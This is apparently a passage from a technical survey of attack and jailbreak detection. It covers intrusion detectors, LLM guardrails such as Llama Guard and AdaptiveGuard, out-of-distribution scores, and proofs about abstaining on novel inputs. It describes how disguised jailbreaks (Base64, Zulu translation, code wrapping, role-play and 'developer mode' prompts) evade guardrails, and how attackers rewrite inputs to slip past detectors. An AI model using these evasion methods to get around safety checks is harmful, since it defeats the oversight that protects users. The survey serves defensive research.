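The anomaly detectors did worst on novel attacks, which they are supposed to be good at catching. They scored a random attack as more unusual than a random harmless flow about 90% of the time. But an attack raised an alarm only if it scored as more unusual than 99% of harmless flows, and few did. This fits Sommer and Paxson's point that ordinary traffic varies widely.

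The supervised results fit their point about similarity. All four classifiers caught all or nearly all held-out flows from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines. This was probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. On held-out password guessing, XGBoost caught 4% and the convolutional network caught none. Chance also affected the results. The random forest caught 81–85% of held-out port scans in two of five runs and 23–26% in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random samples and starting points.

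For novel attacks, misses are as serious as false alarms, which Axelsson treated as the limiting factor. With 100 novel attacks in a million inputs, Zaro's isolation forest would catch about ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but catch even fewer attacks.

Other tests look more favourable because attacks make up a large share of their inputs. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025), a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary data, caught 8,623 of 13,261 unknown attacks and raised 882 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms were real, but half the test inputs were attacks. If only 100 in a million inputs were attacks, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

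*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the best result on held-out attack families. Its detector looks for attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, so a held-out one may closely resemble the rest. Each test also had only about 1,000 harmless prompts. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on that many prompts, but it would raise about 3,000 per million harmless inputs.

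Harmless prompts can be as varied as harmless traffic. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested injection detectors on harmless prompts about security and related subjects, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks. A classifier that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data blocked 31% of such prompts from public collections. A simple rule-based signature detector caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test data and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 23% of a harder set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates should be lower in normal use.

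### Variants, explanations and upkeep

As with the rules for the ciphered message, a signature covers variants of an attack only if its author made it general enough, which also causes more false alarms. Axelsson added that attackers can study the signatures in any commercial product. An anomaly detector judges an attack by how unusual it looks, whether or not it is a variant of an old one, and the attacker has some control over that. When Zaro used a search algorithm to make large changes to the features an attacker can control, the isolation forest's detection rate fell to 0.5%. Supervised classifiers did best with small variations, as the table shows.

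Signatures are easier to explain than anomaly scores. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (Silva, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) shows an alert from a rule for non-web traffic on port 443, which normally carries web traffic. An analyst who reads the rule's name knows what to check, and can edit the rule if it keeps firing on something harmless. An anomaly detector compares a single score with a threshold, which, according to *IDSForge* (2026), leaves the boundary of ordinary behaviour implicit and hard to interpret.

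Signature detectors need new signatures as new attacks appear, and in *Hybrid IDS Using Signature-Based and Anomaly-Based Detection*, Boutassetta, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) call adding them slow and expensive. Anomaly detectors don't need a new rule for each attack, but their models go out of date as people adopt new software and habits. These gradual changes affect signature detectors only when the new activity happens to match a signature.

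False positive rates can rise within a few days. Zaro set thresholds for three of the supervised classifiers on the earlier part of five days' traffic, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and measured 1.4–1.6% on the later part. That would mean 4,000–6,000 extra false alarms per million harmless inputs. An anomaly detector that sets its threshold on past traffic has the same problem. Retraining it on recent traffic helps, but Axelsson warned that an attacker who changes behaviour slowly enough may train it to treat the attack as normal.

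### Signatures first, then a learned detector

Signature and anomaly detectors fail on different inputs, so many systems combine them. Usually, as Boutassetta and colleagues describe, a signature match raises an alarm and everything else goes to an anomaly detector. CAITLYN also runs its rules first, with a language model as the second tier. These designs send an unmatched input to the next detector instead of assuming it is ordinary.

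Signature checks run first mainly because they are fast. CASCADE's rule engine took a median of 0.6 milliseconds per request, versus 12 milliseconds for the pipeline with a semantic comparison added and over two seconds when a language model reviewed the request. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) gives another reason to keep the first layer simple: an attacker can try to instruct a detector that follows instructions in text.

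An attack gets through a system of this kind only if both the rules and the learned detector miss it, but multiplying their miss rates usually underestimates how many attacks get through. Suppose the rules miss 40% of attacks and the learned detector misses 10%. If the failures were independent, 4% would get through. If the rules also miss every attack that the learned detector misses, 10% get through, the same share as without the rules. Novel attacks make the second case more likely because they are absent from both the rules and the training data.

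False alarms also make up a larger share of the learned detector's output when it runs after the rules. If the rules catch 80 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs, the detector has 20 left to find among almost as many harmless inputs as before. With a 90% detection rate, which is optimistic for attacks that no rule covers, and a 0.01% false positive rate, it would raise 18 real alarms and 100 false ones. About 15% of its alarms would be real, compared with 47% if it ran alone.

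Designers must also decide whether the second layer can overrule a match. Allowing this lets the second layer clear the rules' false alarms, but it may also release attacks that the rules caught. In CASCADE's full pipeline, the later stages can overrule the rule module, which is different from the one described above. On 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless inputs, that module flagged 2,906 of the attacks but also 801 of the harmless inputs. The later stages cleared 750 of those false alarms and flagged 468 attacks that the rules had missed. But they also flagged 127 more harmless inputs and released 77 attacks that the rules had flagged.

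In total, 182 attacks passed: those 77 and another 105 that neither the rules nor the later stages flagged. A language model added as a reviewer caught none of them because it received only inputs already marked for review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed the system on the same collection, so it would probably miss a larger share of novel attacks.

Silva and colleagues run Suricata's rules, a supervised classifier and an isolation forest side by side and combine the results. In a staged attack, the intruder opened a remote command connection over port 443. The rule for non-web traffic fired, while both learned models returned "Normal", so the system would have missed the attack if they could overrule the rule. The system raises no alert when only the isolation forest flags something. This avoids many of the false alarms expected from the base-rate calculation, but it also means that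 a novel attack flagged only by the isolation forest will raise no alert.

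## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Zaro's anomaly detectors used features such as packet counts to measure how unusual a network flow was. Text has no such ready-made features, so a detector meant to abstain on novel messages usually gets its features from a neural network. It reduces the network's outputs or internal activations for a message to a single number, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and treats the message as OOD if the score is past a threshold. The system can then abstain, block the message or learn from it.

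### Four common scores

Suppose a classifier has the classes "attack" and "ordinary". For an input x, it computes a raw output z_c for each class c, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x), where p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A low confidence score suggests an OOD input. The ciphered message discussed earlier was accepted with a score of 0.97. With two classes, the score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 5 and 1 give 0.98, as do logits of 1 and −3.

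The energy score also reflects the size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

An input with logits of 5 and 1 has an energy of about −5.02, and one with logits of 1 and −3 has an energy of about −1.02. Higher energy means no class received a large logit, so the second input looks less familiar even though the classifier is equally confident about both.

The Mahalanobis distance uses activations from inside the network. Let f(x) be the list of activations for x, μ_c the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The distance to class c is

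d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. If the activations are uncorrelated, being 5 units off on one with a standard deviation of 1 counts as much as being 50 units off on one with a standard deviation of 10.

The nearest-neighbour score is the mean distance from x to its k closest training examples x_1, …, x_k:

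d(x) = (1/k) Σ_i ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖.

Scoring an input by its distance to the nearest training examples suits ordinary inputs that form many separate clusters, because it doesn't assume that each class gathers around a single average. However, the detector has to store the training examples and search them for every new input.

### A nearest-neighbour example

Suppose a detector stores 1,000 ordinary prompts and uses k = 3. To set the threshold, it scores each stored prompt against the other 999, since a prompt compared with itself would have a distance of zero. It then sorts the 1,000 scores. If the 990th is 0.8, that is the 99th percentile, and only ten stored prompts score higher. Four new messages arrive:

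| Message | Distances to the three nearest prompts | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about resetting a router | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | Familiar |
| Ciphered request for a phishing email | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 3.0 | OOD |
| Harmless question in Zulu | 1.8, 2.9, 4.0 | 2.9 | OOD |
| Plain-English request for help in facilitating gambling | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | Familiar |

The detector correctly scores both the cipher and the Zulu question as unfamiliar, but only one of them is an attack. The gambling request passes because it resembles the stored prompts.

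The threshold should flag about 1% of ordinary messages from the same source as the stored ones. It doesn't guarantee that any particular share of attacks will be caught, because it was set without any examples of attacks.

Some detectors store known attacks instead. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses the same mean distance but takes only harmful queries as references, because they form a tight cluster in its features while harmless ones vary widely. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares each message with 13,811 known English jailbreaks, using features meant to match across languages. Both designs flag messages that are close to the stored attacks, so a message far from all of them passes, as it would with a signature detector.

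### Why uncertainty and distance are not novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that classifier scores cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax probability and energy are computed from the scores a classifier gives its training labels, and it can score one of those labels highly even when none fits the input. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it was right on 96% of familiar pairs. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted over 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and over 92% from another.

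Distances have a different weakness. They depend on the classifier's features, and a classifier learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aircraft, cats and trucks, so it never needed to tell cats from dogs. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance level.) A guardrail trained on violence and fraud may likewise have no features that set gambling apart.

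Training on examples of OOD inputs helps only if they resemble the ones that later arrive. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A model that estimates how probable an input is under ordinary use doesn't depend on a classifier's labels. Li and colleagues show its limits with an example that has a single feature. The feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for ordinary inputs and around 2 for OOD inputs. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at −2 is far more likely to be ordinary than one at 2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating larger values as more unusual gives 0.92, but a designer would have to know in advance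 which side the OOD inputs lie on.

### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that uses an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to determine when to update itself. They first tested Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, on 100 unsafe prompts and on the same prompts disguised in three ways.

| Form of the request | Share blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
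| Plain language | 72% |
| SmartGPT (splits the request into pieces for the model to join) | 50% |
| Code Chameleon (hides the request in program code) | 20% |
| Base64 (a standard text encoding) | 12% |

The requests were equally harmful in every form, so the disguise caused the drop. Decoding the text first, as CASCADE does, would handle Base64 without an OOD score.

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard by training GPT-2, a small language model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all in plain language and under 100 characters. A second training objective used energy to separate these prompts from 17,176 jailbreaks, which served as examples of OOD inputs. In use, the system averages the activations from the model's second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the result to the average safe prompt and to the average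 unsafe one. If the smaller distance exceeds the threshold, the system treats the prompt as OOD and updates the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The main test had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 plain-language prompts, 640 of them unsafe. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of training scores, the Mahalanobis distance did better than energy and two other scores. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks (or 94.5%, based on the count of 992 given elsewhere in the paper). Of the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, which implies that it also flagged about 33 plain-language prompts, or 3.5% of them. That is more than the expected 1%, so even plain prompts from the same collection differed somewhat from the training data.

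For each attack type, Yang and colleagues then updated the guardrail on detected jailbreaks, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others of the same type. AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. Base64 and Zulu translations took longer than most. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the plain-language prompts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value. It ended at about 85%, compared with 80% for the larger version of Llama Guard.

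When one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten attack types in turn, it blocked every test attack. When training on each type stopped once it blocked 95%, it blocked 98% on average, with lower rates for Base64 (86%) and Zulu (92%). Yang and colleagues tested each type after training on it, so these figures don't show whether AdaptiveGuard still blocked the earlier types at the end.

Results are likely to be worse in use, for several reasons. The ten attack types may resemble some of the 17,176 jailbreaks used in training. Many jailbreaks also wrap the request in a long template, and all the training prompts were short, so the score may partly have detected length. Most importantly, the updates used only correctly flagged jailbreaks. The procedure as described has no step for checking whether a flagged prompt is an attack, and the tests included no harmless prompts that were unusual in form.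 A guardrail updated on harmful requests in Zulu may learn to block all Zulu prompts, and an F1 score on English prompts would not reveal this.

### Detectors trained only on safe prompts

A detector trained without attacks can't overfit to particular ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, T3, which converts each prompt into numerical features with three language encoders. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt's nearest neighbours overlap with those of safe prompts. A statistical model of these measures, fitted only to safe prompts, then gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. For the main jailbreak tests, they trained T3 on 40,000 safe prompts.

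Ganguly and colleagues describe their main error measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But their published figures are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. For example, on one benchmark with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful test prompts, the error is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. Under either definition, one error rate is fixed at 5% and the table gives the other.

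| Benchmark of harmful prompts | T3 (two versions) | Energy, nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score alone |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16–17% | 98–100% |
| JailbreakBench | 45–54% | 96–98% |
| HarmBench | 59–67% | 96–99% |
| XSTest | 81–88% | 98–100% |

T3 is much better than the simple scores, but on three of these benchmarks it would still misclassify about half or more of the prompts in one class, either safe or harmful. The simple scores often had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rate harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. This can happen if the harmful prompts are plain and alike while the safe ones cover many subjects.

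T3's advantage also depends partly on testing many prompts at once, because two of its four measures compare each prompt with the others being tested. Without those two measures, the error on four benchmarks of harmful text rose from under 2% to 21–35%. A lone attack among ordinary messages may therefore be harder to detect than one in a test set full of attacks.

The choice of features seems to matter more than the scoring formula. The Mahalanobis distance was the best score in AdaptiveGuard, whose features came from a model trained on jailbreaks, but it did very badly on Ganguly and colleagues' general-purpose text features. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the activations of six language models and got AUROCs of 0.76–0.91. They also developed two detectors that first convert the activations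 into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. One then groups safe prompts into clusters and scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only the most frequently active features.

The better of Chen and colleagues' two detectors scored 0.79–0.94, depending on the model. A simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe prompts scored 0.97–0.99 on the same tests. The classifier's advantage may shrink on new attacks, which is why Chen and colleagues don't use labelled attacks.

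### Harmless inputs that look unusual

Few of these tests measure how often a detector flags harmless messages in an unusual form. Ganguly and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.95 for one version of T3 on harmful prompts in 14 languages, but they used the same pool of safe prompts for every language. A detector that flagged everything in Hindi would do well on such a test. Their AUROC of over 0.99 for harmful prompts about code has the same problem, because they compared those prompts with general-purpose safe ones. Neither result includes a false positive rate for harmless prompts in Hindi or about code, and AdaptiveGuard's tests don't include one for harmless prompts in Zulu.

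The available figures are for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *SelfGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector for combined text and images, checks for three kinds of deviation: mismatched text and images, harmful-sounding wording and manipulated formatting. The paper measured false alarms on three sets of 218 harmless inputs, one set for each kind. The detector flagged the most inputs in the harmful-sounding set, 40 of 218 (18.35%). Other detectors in the comparison flagged more.

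Ganguly and colleagues ran a similar test on OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that language models tend to refuse. They first trained a copy of T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from the same collection. Its error was 22–25%. The paper defines this error as the share of safe prompts flagged, but the figure is more likely the share of harmful prompts that passed. An operator could also train T3 on code, specialist text or rarer languages, since a prompt stops being unfamiliar once the training data include enough like it. But attacks in the same style could then pass too.

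### New harm in ordinary language

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, can also miss a request like the gambling one. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested perplexity on handwritten jailbreaks aimed at the model Llama 2. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.96 on a jailbreak that dictates how the answer must begin, but only 0.52 on AIM, which asks the model in fluent English to play an amoral character. It scored 0.43 and 0.55 on two jailbreaks that ask the model to pretend it is in "developer mode".

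Perplexity reveals little about the form of these prompts, but a detector could look for unusual framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a model's activations into parts representing a request's goal and its framing, then looks for anomalies in the framing. The detector's accuracy changed little when the goals were absent from the data used to set it up. This helps when a new harmful goal has suspicious framing, such as a far-fetched story. It should help much less when a new goal is stated plainly, because there is no unusual framing to detect.

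Scores based on meaning have a better chance of detecting a new attack, as long as the harm is far from ordinary subjects. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 prompts from an attack called HILL, which rewrites harmful requests to look like a student's ordinary questions. T3 still had an AUROC of 0.98. But 46 prompts made by one method may share a telltale style that another writer's prompts might lack.

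T3 failed on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other. The preferred answers served as the safe examples, and neither T3 nor any other method tested was significantly better than chance at picking out the rejected ones. The safe examples contained a lot of toxic text, and the encoders' features for the two sets were almost identical. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that such methods work when safe and harmful text are separable, and suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent.

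### When OOD detection can be learned

More training data would not always solve these problems. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a learner that sees only ordinary examples and must later recognise OOD ones. They call the problem learnable if the learner's error approaches that of the best rule available to it as the training set grows. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions considered.

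Their first impossibility result concerns distributions that may overlap. For example, suppose half of ordinary messages are about chemistry and half about passwords, and the learner can distinguish only the subject. Later, half of all messages are OOD, and these are either all about chemistry or all about passwords. Flagging the subject of the OOD messages catches all of them but also flags half of the ordinary ones, so the error rate is 25%. Flagging the other subject gives 75%, and flagging everything or nothing gives 50%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to choose the right rule, and any rule it picks has an error rate of at least 50% in at least one case.

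Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, the non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but there are so many possible messages that the result offers little practical assurance. They conclude that nobody should expect one OOD detector to work everywhere.

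*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gets more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learning requires one number of training examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution the assumptions allow. Non-uniform learning lets that number depend on the distribution. The learner still eventually stops with the required accuracy and confidence, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

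| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD inputs do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of at least a known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Possible | Possible if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ordinary region is convex (has no holes or dents) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
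| As above, and ordinary inputs are spread continuously, with no single point having positive probability mass | Possible | Impossible |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. OOD inputs are hard to detect because a finite sample always leaves space between its points. An input that falls there may be OOD or an ordinary one the learner hasn't seen, and without a further assumption the sample is consistent with both.

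This ambiguity disappears if every OOD input is known to be more than a distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples fill in the ordinary region. If that region has a known maximum size, a known number of small balls can cover it, which limits how many examples the learner needs.

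That number may be enormous. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions, but 10^1024 in the 1,024 dimensions of a common text encoder. Ordinary text presumably occupies only a tiny fraction of these cells, which would explain why detectors work at all. Assuming that similar safe prompts share a few active features, Chen and colleagues prove that far fewer examples are needed. The number then grows in proportion to the number of shared features, but only logarithmically with the total number of dimensions.

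Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such helpful properties. An attacker can remove these properties, for example by rewriting an attack until it lies within τ of an ordinary message.

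## What can be proved about abstaining on novel inputs

Garov and Chaudhuri's results concern recognising out-of-distribution inputs, which an attack detector does not strictly need to do. It can fail to recognise that an input is unfamiliar as long as its verdict is right, and it can abstain when the verdict might be wrong. Several proofs bound how often such a detector gives wrong verdicts or abstains needlessly, whatever inputs an attacker sends, but they rest on assumptions that often fail in attack detection.

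### Repeating one mistake

No such guarantee is possible for a detector that must always give a verdict. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who finds one input the detector gets wrong can keep sending it. A detector that errs on one regular input in a million may therefore err on everything the attacker sends.

Learning from each mistake doesn't always help. Suppose that every input is a number between 0 and 1, and that it is an attack if it is at or above some unknown threshold. If 0.2 has turned out to be harmless and 0.6 an attack, the threshold is somewhere between them, and an attacker can send 0.4. Whichever verdict the detector gives, some threshold that fits everything seen so far makes it wrong. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely, each time sending a number from the narrower gap that remains. If the inputs arrived at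 random instead, the detector would make only about log T mistakes in T rounds.

The rules in this example are very simple by a common measure of complexity, the VC dimension, d. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can label any one number either way, but they can't flag the lower of two numbers and pass the higher, so d = 1. Rules that flag every number between two endpoints have d = 2. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random inputs. When an attacker chooses the inputs, the number of mistakes depends on another measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for thresholds.

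### Rejectron on intervals

Goldwasser and colleagues allow the detector to abstain and also let it see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it gives any verdicts. The batch helps because a repeated attack may look normal by itself but forms a suspicious cluster. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled training inputs.
2. Among the classifiers in the same class that agree with h on every training input, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.
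3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the inputs that remain until no rival disagrees with h that often, then use h for those inputs.

Suppose attacks are the numbers between two unknown endpoints. In the training data, 2 and 9 are harmless, and 4, 5 and 6 are attacks, so h might flag everything from 4 to 6. A batch of 100 test inputs contains 30 copies of 7, one 3, and 69 numbers whose labels the training data already settle. Let ε be 5%. The interval from 3 to 8 fits the training data as well as h does, but it disagrees with h on the 3 and all 30 copies of 7, and no rival disagrees on more test inputs. Rejectron therefore rejects everything from 3 to just below 4 and everything above 6 up to 8. No remaining test input is in dispute, so it stops. If the batch had held only one copy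 of 7, the rival would have disagreed with h on two inputs, which is below the 5% limit. Rejectron would have accepted h's harmless labels for both the 3 and the 7, which might be wrong.

The same method works when the training data contain no attacks. Then h passes everything, and the true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Rejectron rejects the test inputs in any gap that holds more than five of them and passes the rest. Since the true interval fits inside one gap, at most five attacks get through. If an attacker sends the same attack a hundred times, Rejectron rejects every copy, but if the attacker sends it only five times, all five may get through.

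The error limit holds because the true rule is itself a possible rival. It agrees with all the training labels, so the search would have continued if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs. Rejectron also rarely rejects regular inputs. It never rejects a training input, and a region that contains none of many training inputs probably contains little regular traffic.

### PQ learning

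Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of guarantee PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the test inputs, which may be completely different. A PQ learner must satisfy

Pr[reject x, for x from P] + Pr[accept x and misclassify it, for x from Q] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P and Q and any true rule in the class. It must do so in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time and with a reasonable number of examples. The definition limits rejections of inputs from P because no detector can promise to accept most inputs from Q. If every test input came from a region without training data, the detector might have to reject them all.

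With n training inputs and n test inputs, Rejectron keeps the rejection rate on P to ε\* and the error rate on Q to 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the limits are about 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With n = 1,000,000, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limits shrink as √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that this rate is the best possible in general, since for any d there is a class of rules for which every learner's expected total of rejections and errors is at least a constant times √(d/n). When P and Q are the same, ordinary learning has a much faster rate of d/n.

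A second theorem covers an attacker who knows the trained classifier and can rewrite any part of the test batch. The limits again shrink as √(d/n).

These guarantees are weak for attack detection. The error rate is a share of all test inputs, as in *CORA*, so when attacks are rare, a detector could miss every one and stay within the limit. Also, d for a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters, so a guardrail with billions of parameters would need an impossible amount of data before the limits fell below 100%.

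### A fixed cost for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a faster rate by returning to Chow's approach, in which every abstention has a fixed cost. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their algorithm considers all the classifiers that fit the training data and chooses the abstentions for which the worst-case cost over those classifiers is lowest. The expected cost per test input is then at most

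α × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 10% of test inputs fall in a region that the training data never covered, and the rest are distributed like the training data. If α = 0.2, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.02 + 0.006 = 0.026. The 0.02 is the loss a detector would incur if it were given the uncovered region's exact location and always abstained there. Not having that location adds only 0.006 to the limit.

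This is consistent with the lower bound for PQ learning, because a PQ learner must limit its rejections of inputs from P even if few such inputs appear in the test batch, whereas Kalai and Kanade count only what happens on the test inputs. They also prove a version for an attacker who rewrites part of the batch, in which the first term becomes α times the share of inputs the attacker changed.

### One input at a time

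A guardrail usually has to answer each message before the next arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study this case. At the start, someone fixes the true rule and the distribution of regular traffic. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input.
2. If so, the attacker may choose any input. Otherwise, the input comes at random from regular traffic.
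3. The detector gives one of two verdicts or abstains.
4. The detector learns the input's true label, but never whether the attacker injected it.

Injected inputs can be harmless, because an attacker may use them to mislead the detector, and regular traffic can include familiar attacks. The detector's total error is the number of wrong verdicts on any input plus the number of abstentions on regular inputs. Abstaining on an injected input adds nothing to this total, so an attacker can't raise it just by injecting more inputs.

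In the threshold example, a detector that abstains whenever an input falls in the gap between the known harmless numbers and the known attacks never gives a wrong verdict. As regular inputs accumulate, new ones rarely fall in the gap. Goel and colleagues show that over T rounds the detector abstains on at most 2 log T regular inputs on average, or about 28 in a million rounds.

That strategy is too cautious for intervals. If the detector has seen only harmless numbers, a tiny interval of attacks could lie between any two of them, so it would have to abstain on every new number. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how much the detector still has to learn about regular traffic. Let ρ_k be the probability that the rules consistent with all labels so far can label k random regular inputs in every possible way. When a new input arrives, the detector computes ρ_k once for the rules that label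 it an attack and once for those that label it harmless. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value.

If that verdict is wrong, the true label leaves less than 60% of ρ_k. This can happen only a limited number of times before ρ_k is negligible and the detector, which starts at k = d, moves from k to k − 1. Abstentions on regular inputs are rare because both values can be large for a typical regular input only if the rules can often label k + 1 regular inputs in every way, which is already unlikely by the time the detector reaches k.

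In expectation, the detector gives at most d² log T wrong verdicts and abstains on at most 6d regular inputs. For intervals over a million rounds, that is about 55 wrong verdicts and 12 abstentions, even if the attacker injects most of the inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in the paper's arguments and reaches the same limits. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) reduces the limit on wrong verdicts to order d log T. Its detector combines all values of k into one weighted sum, so it doesn't have to start a new count of mistakes each time k falls. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the limit falls from about 1,400 wrong verdicts to about 480, with at most two expected abstentions on regular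 inputs.

"Knows what it knows" learning, a framework from 2008, is stricter. Goel and colleagues describe it as requiring the learner to predict only when it is certain and to abstain otherwise. Every input may come from an attacker, and every abstention counts. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the true threshold is 1, so all of them are attacks. An attacker who sends 1,000, then 999, then 998 and so on can make the detector abstain every time, because each label settles only the numbers above it. The cautious threshold detector described earlier would also abstain every time, but Goel and colleagues would not count its abstentions on these injected inputs. Their much better guarantee therefore depends on how they count abstentions.

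### When nobody knows the distribution of regular traffic

To compute ρ_k, the detector must know the distribution of regular traffic. Edelman and Goel (*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, 2026) call this a very strong assumption, because estimating the required quantities directly would take a number of samples that grows as a power of T. The detector can't safely estimate them from past inputs either, because the attacker may have injected many of those.

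Edelman and Goel prove that not knowing the distribution makes a detector perform worse, even when d = 1. In their example, the inputs are points on a large tree, and the attacks are the points on one hidden path from the root. Suppose a million rounds consist of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Within a block, the inputs come at random from 1,000 branches of the same point on the path. Only one of those branches continues the path. One block, chosen at random, is regular traffic, and the attacker injects all the others. The blocks look alike, so the detector can't tell which one is regular traffic.

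Until the right branch appears, a verdict of "harmless" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and an abstention has the same chance of falling on a regular input. Either way, the detector makes hundreds of errors over the million rounds, and the total grows as √T. When the detector is given the distribution, the total grows only as log T.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues later improved it to the best possible rate. Both results assume that the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance.

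| Distribution of regular traffic | Attacker | Wrong verdicts | Abstentions on regular inputs | Source |
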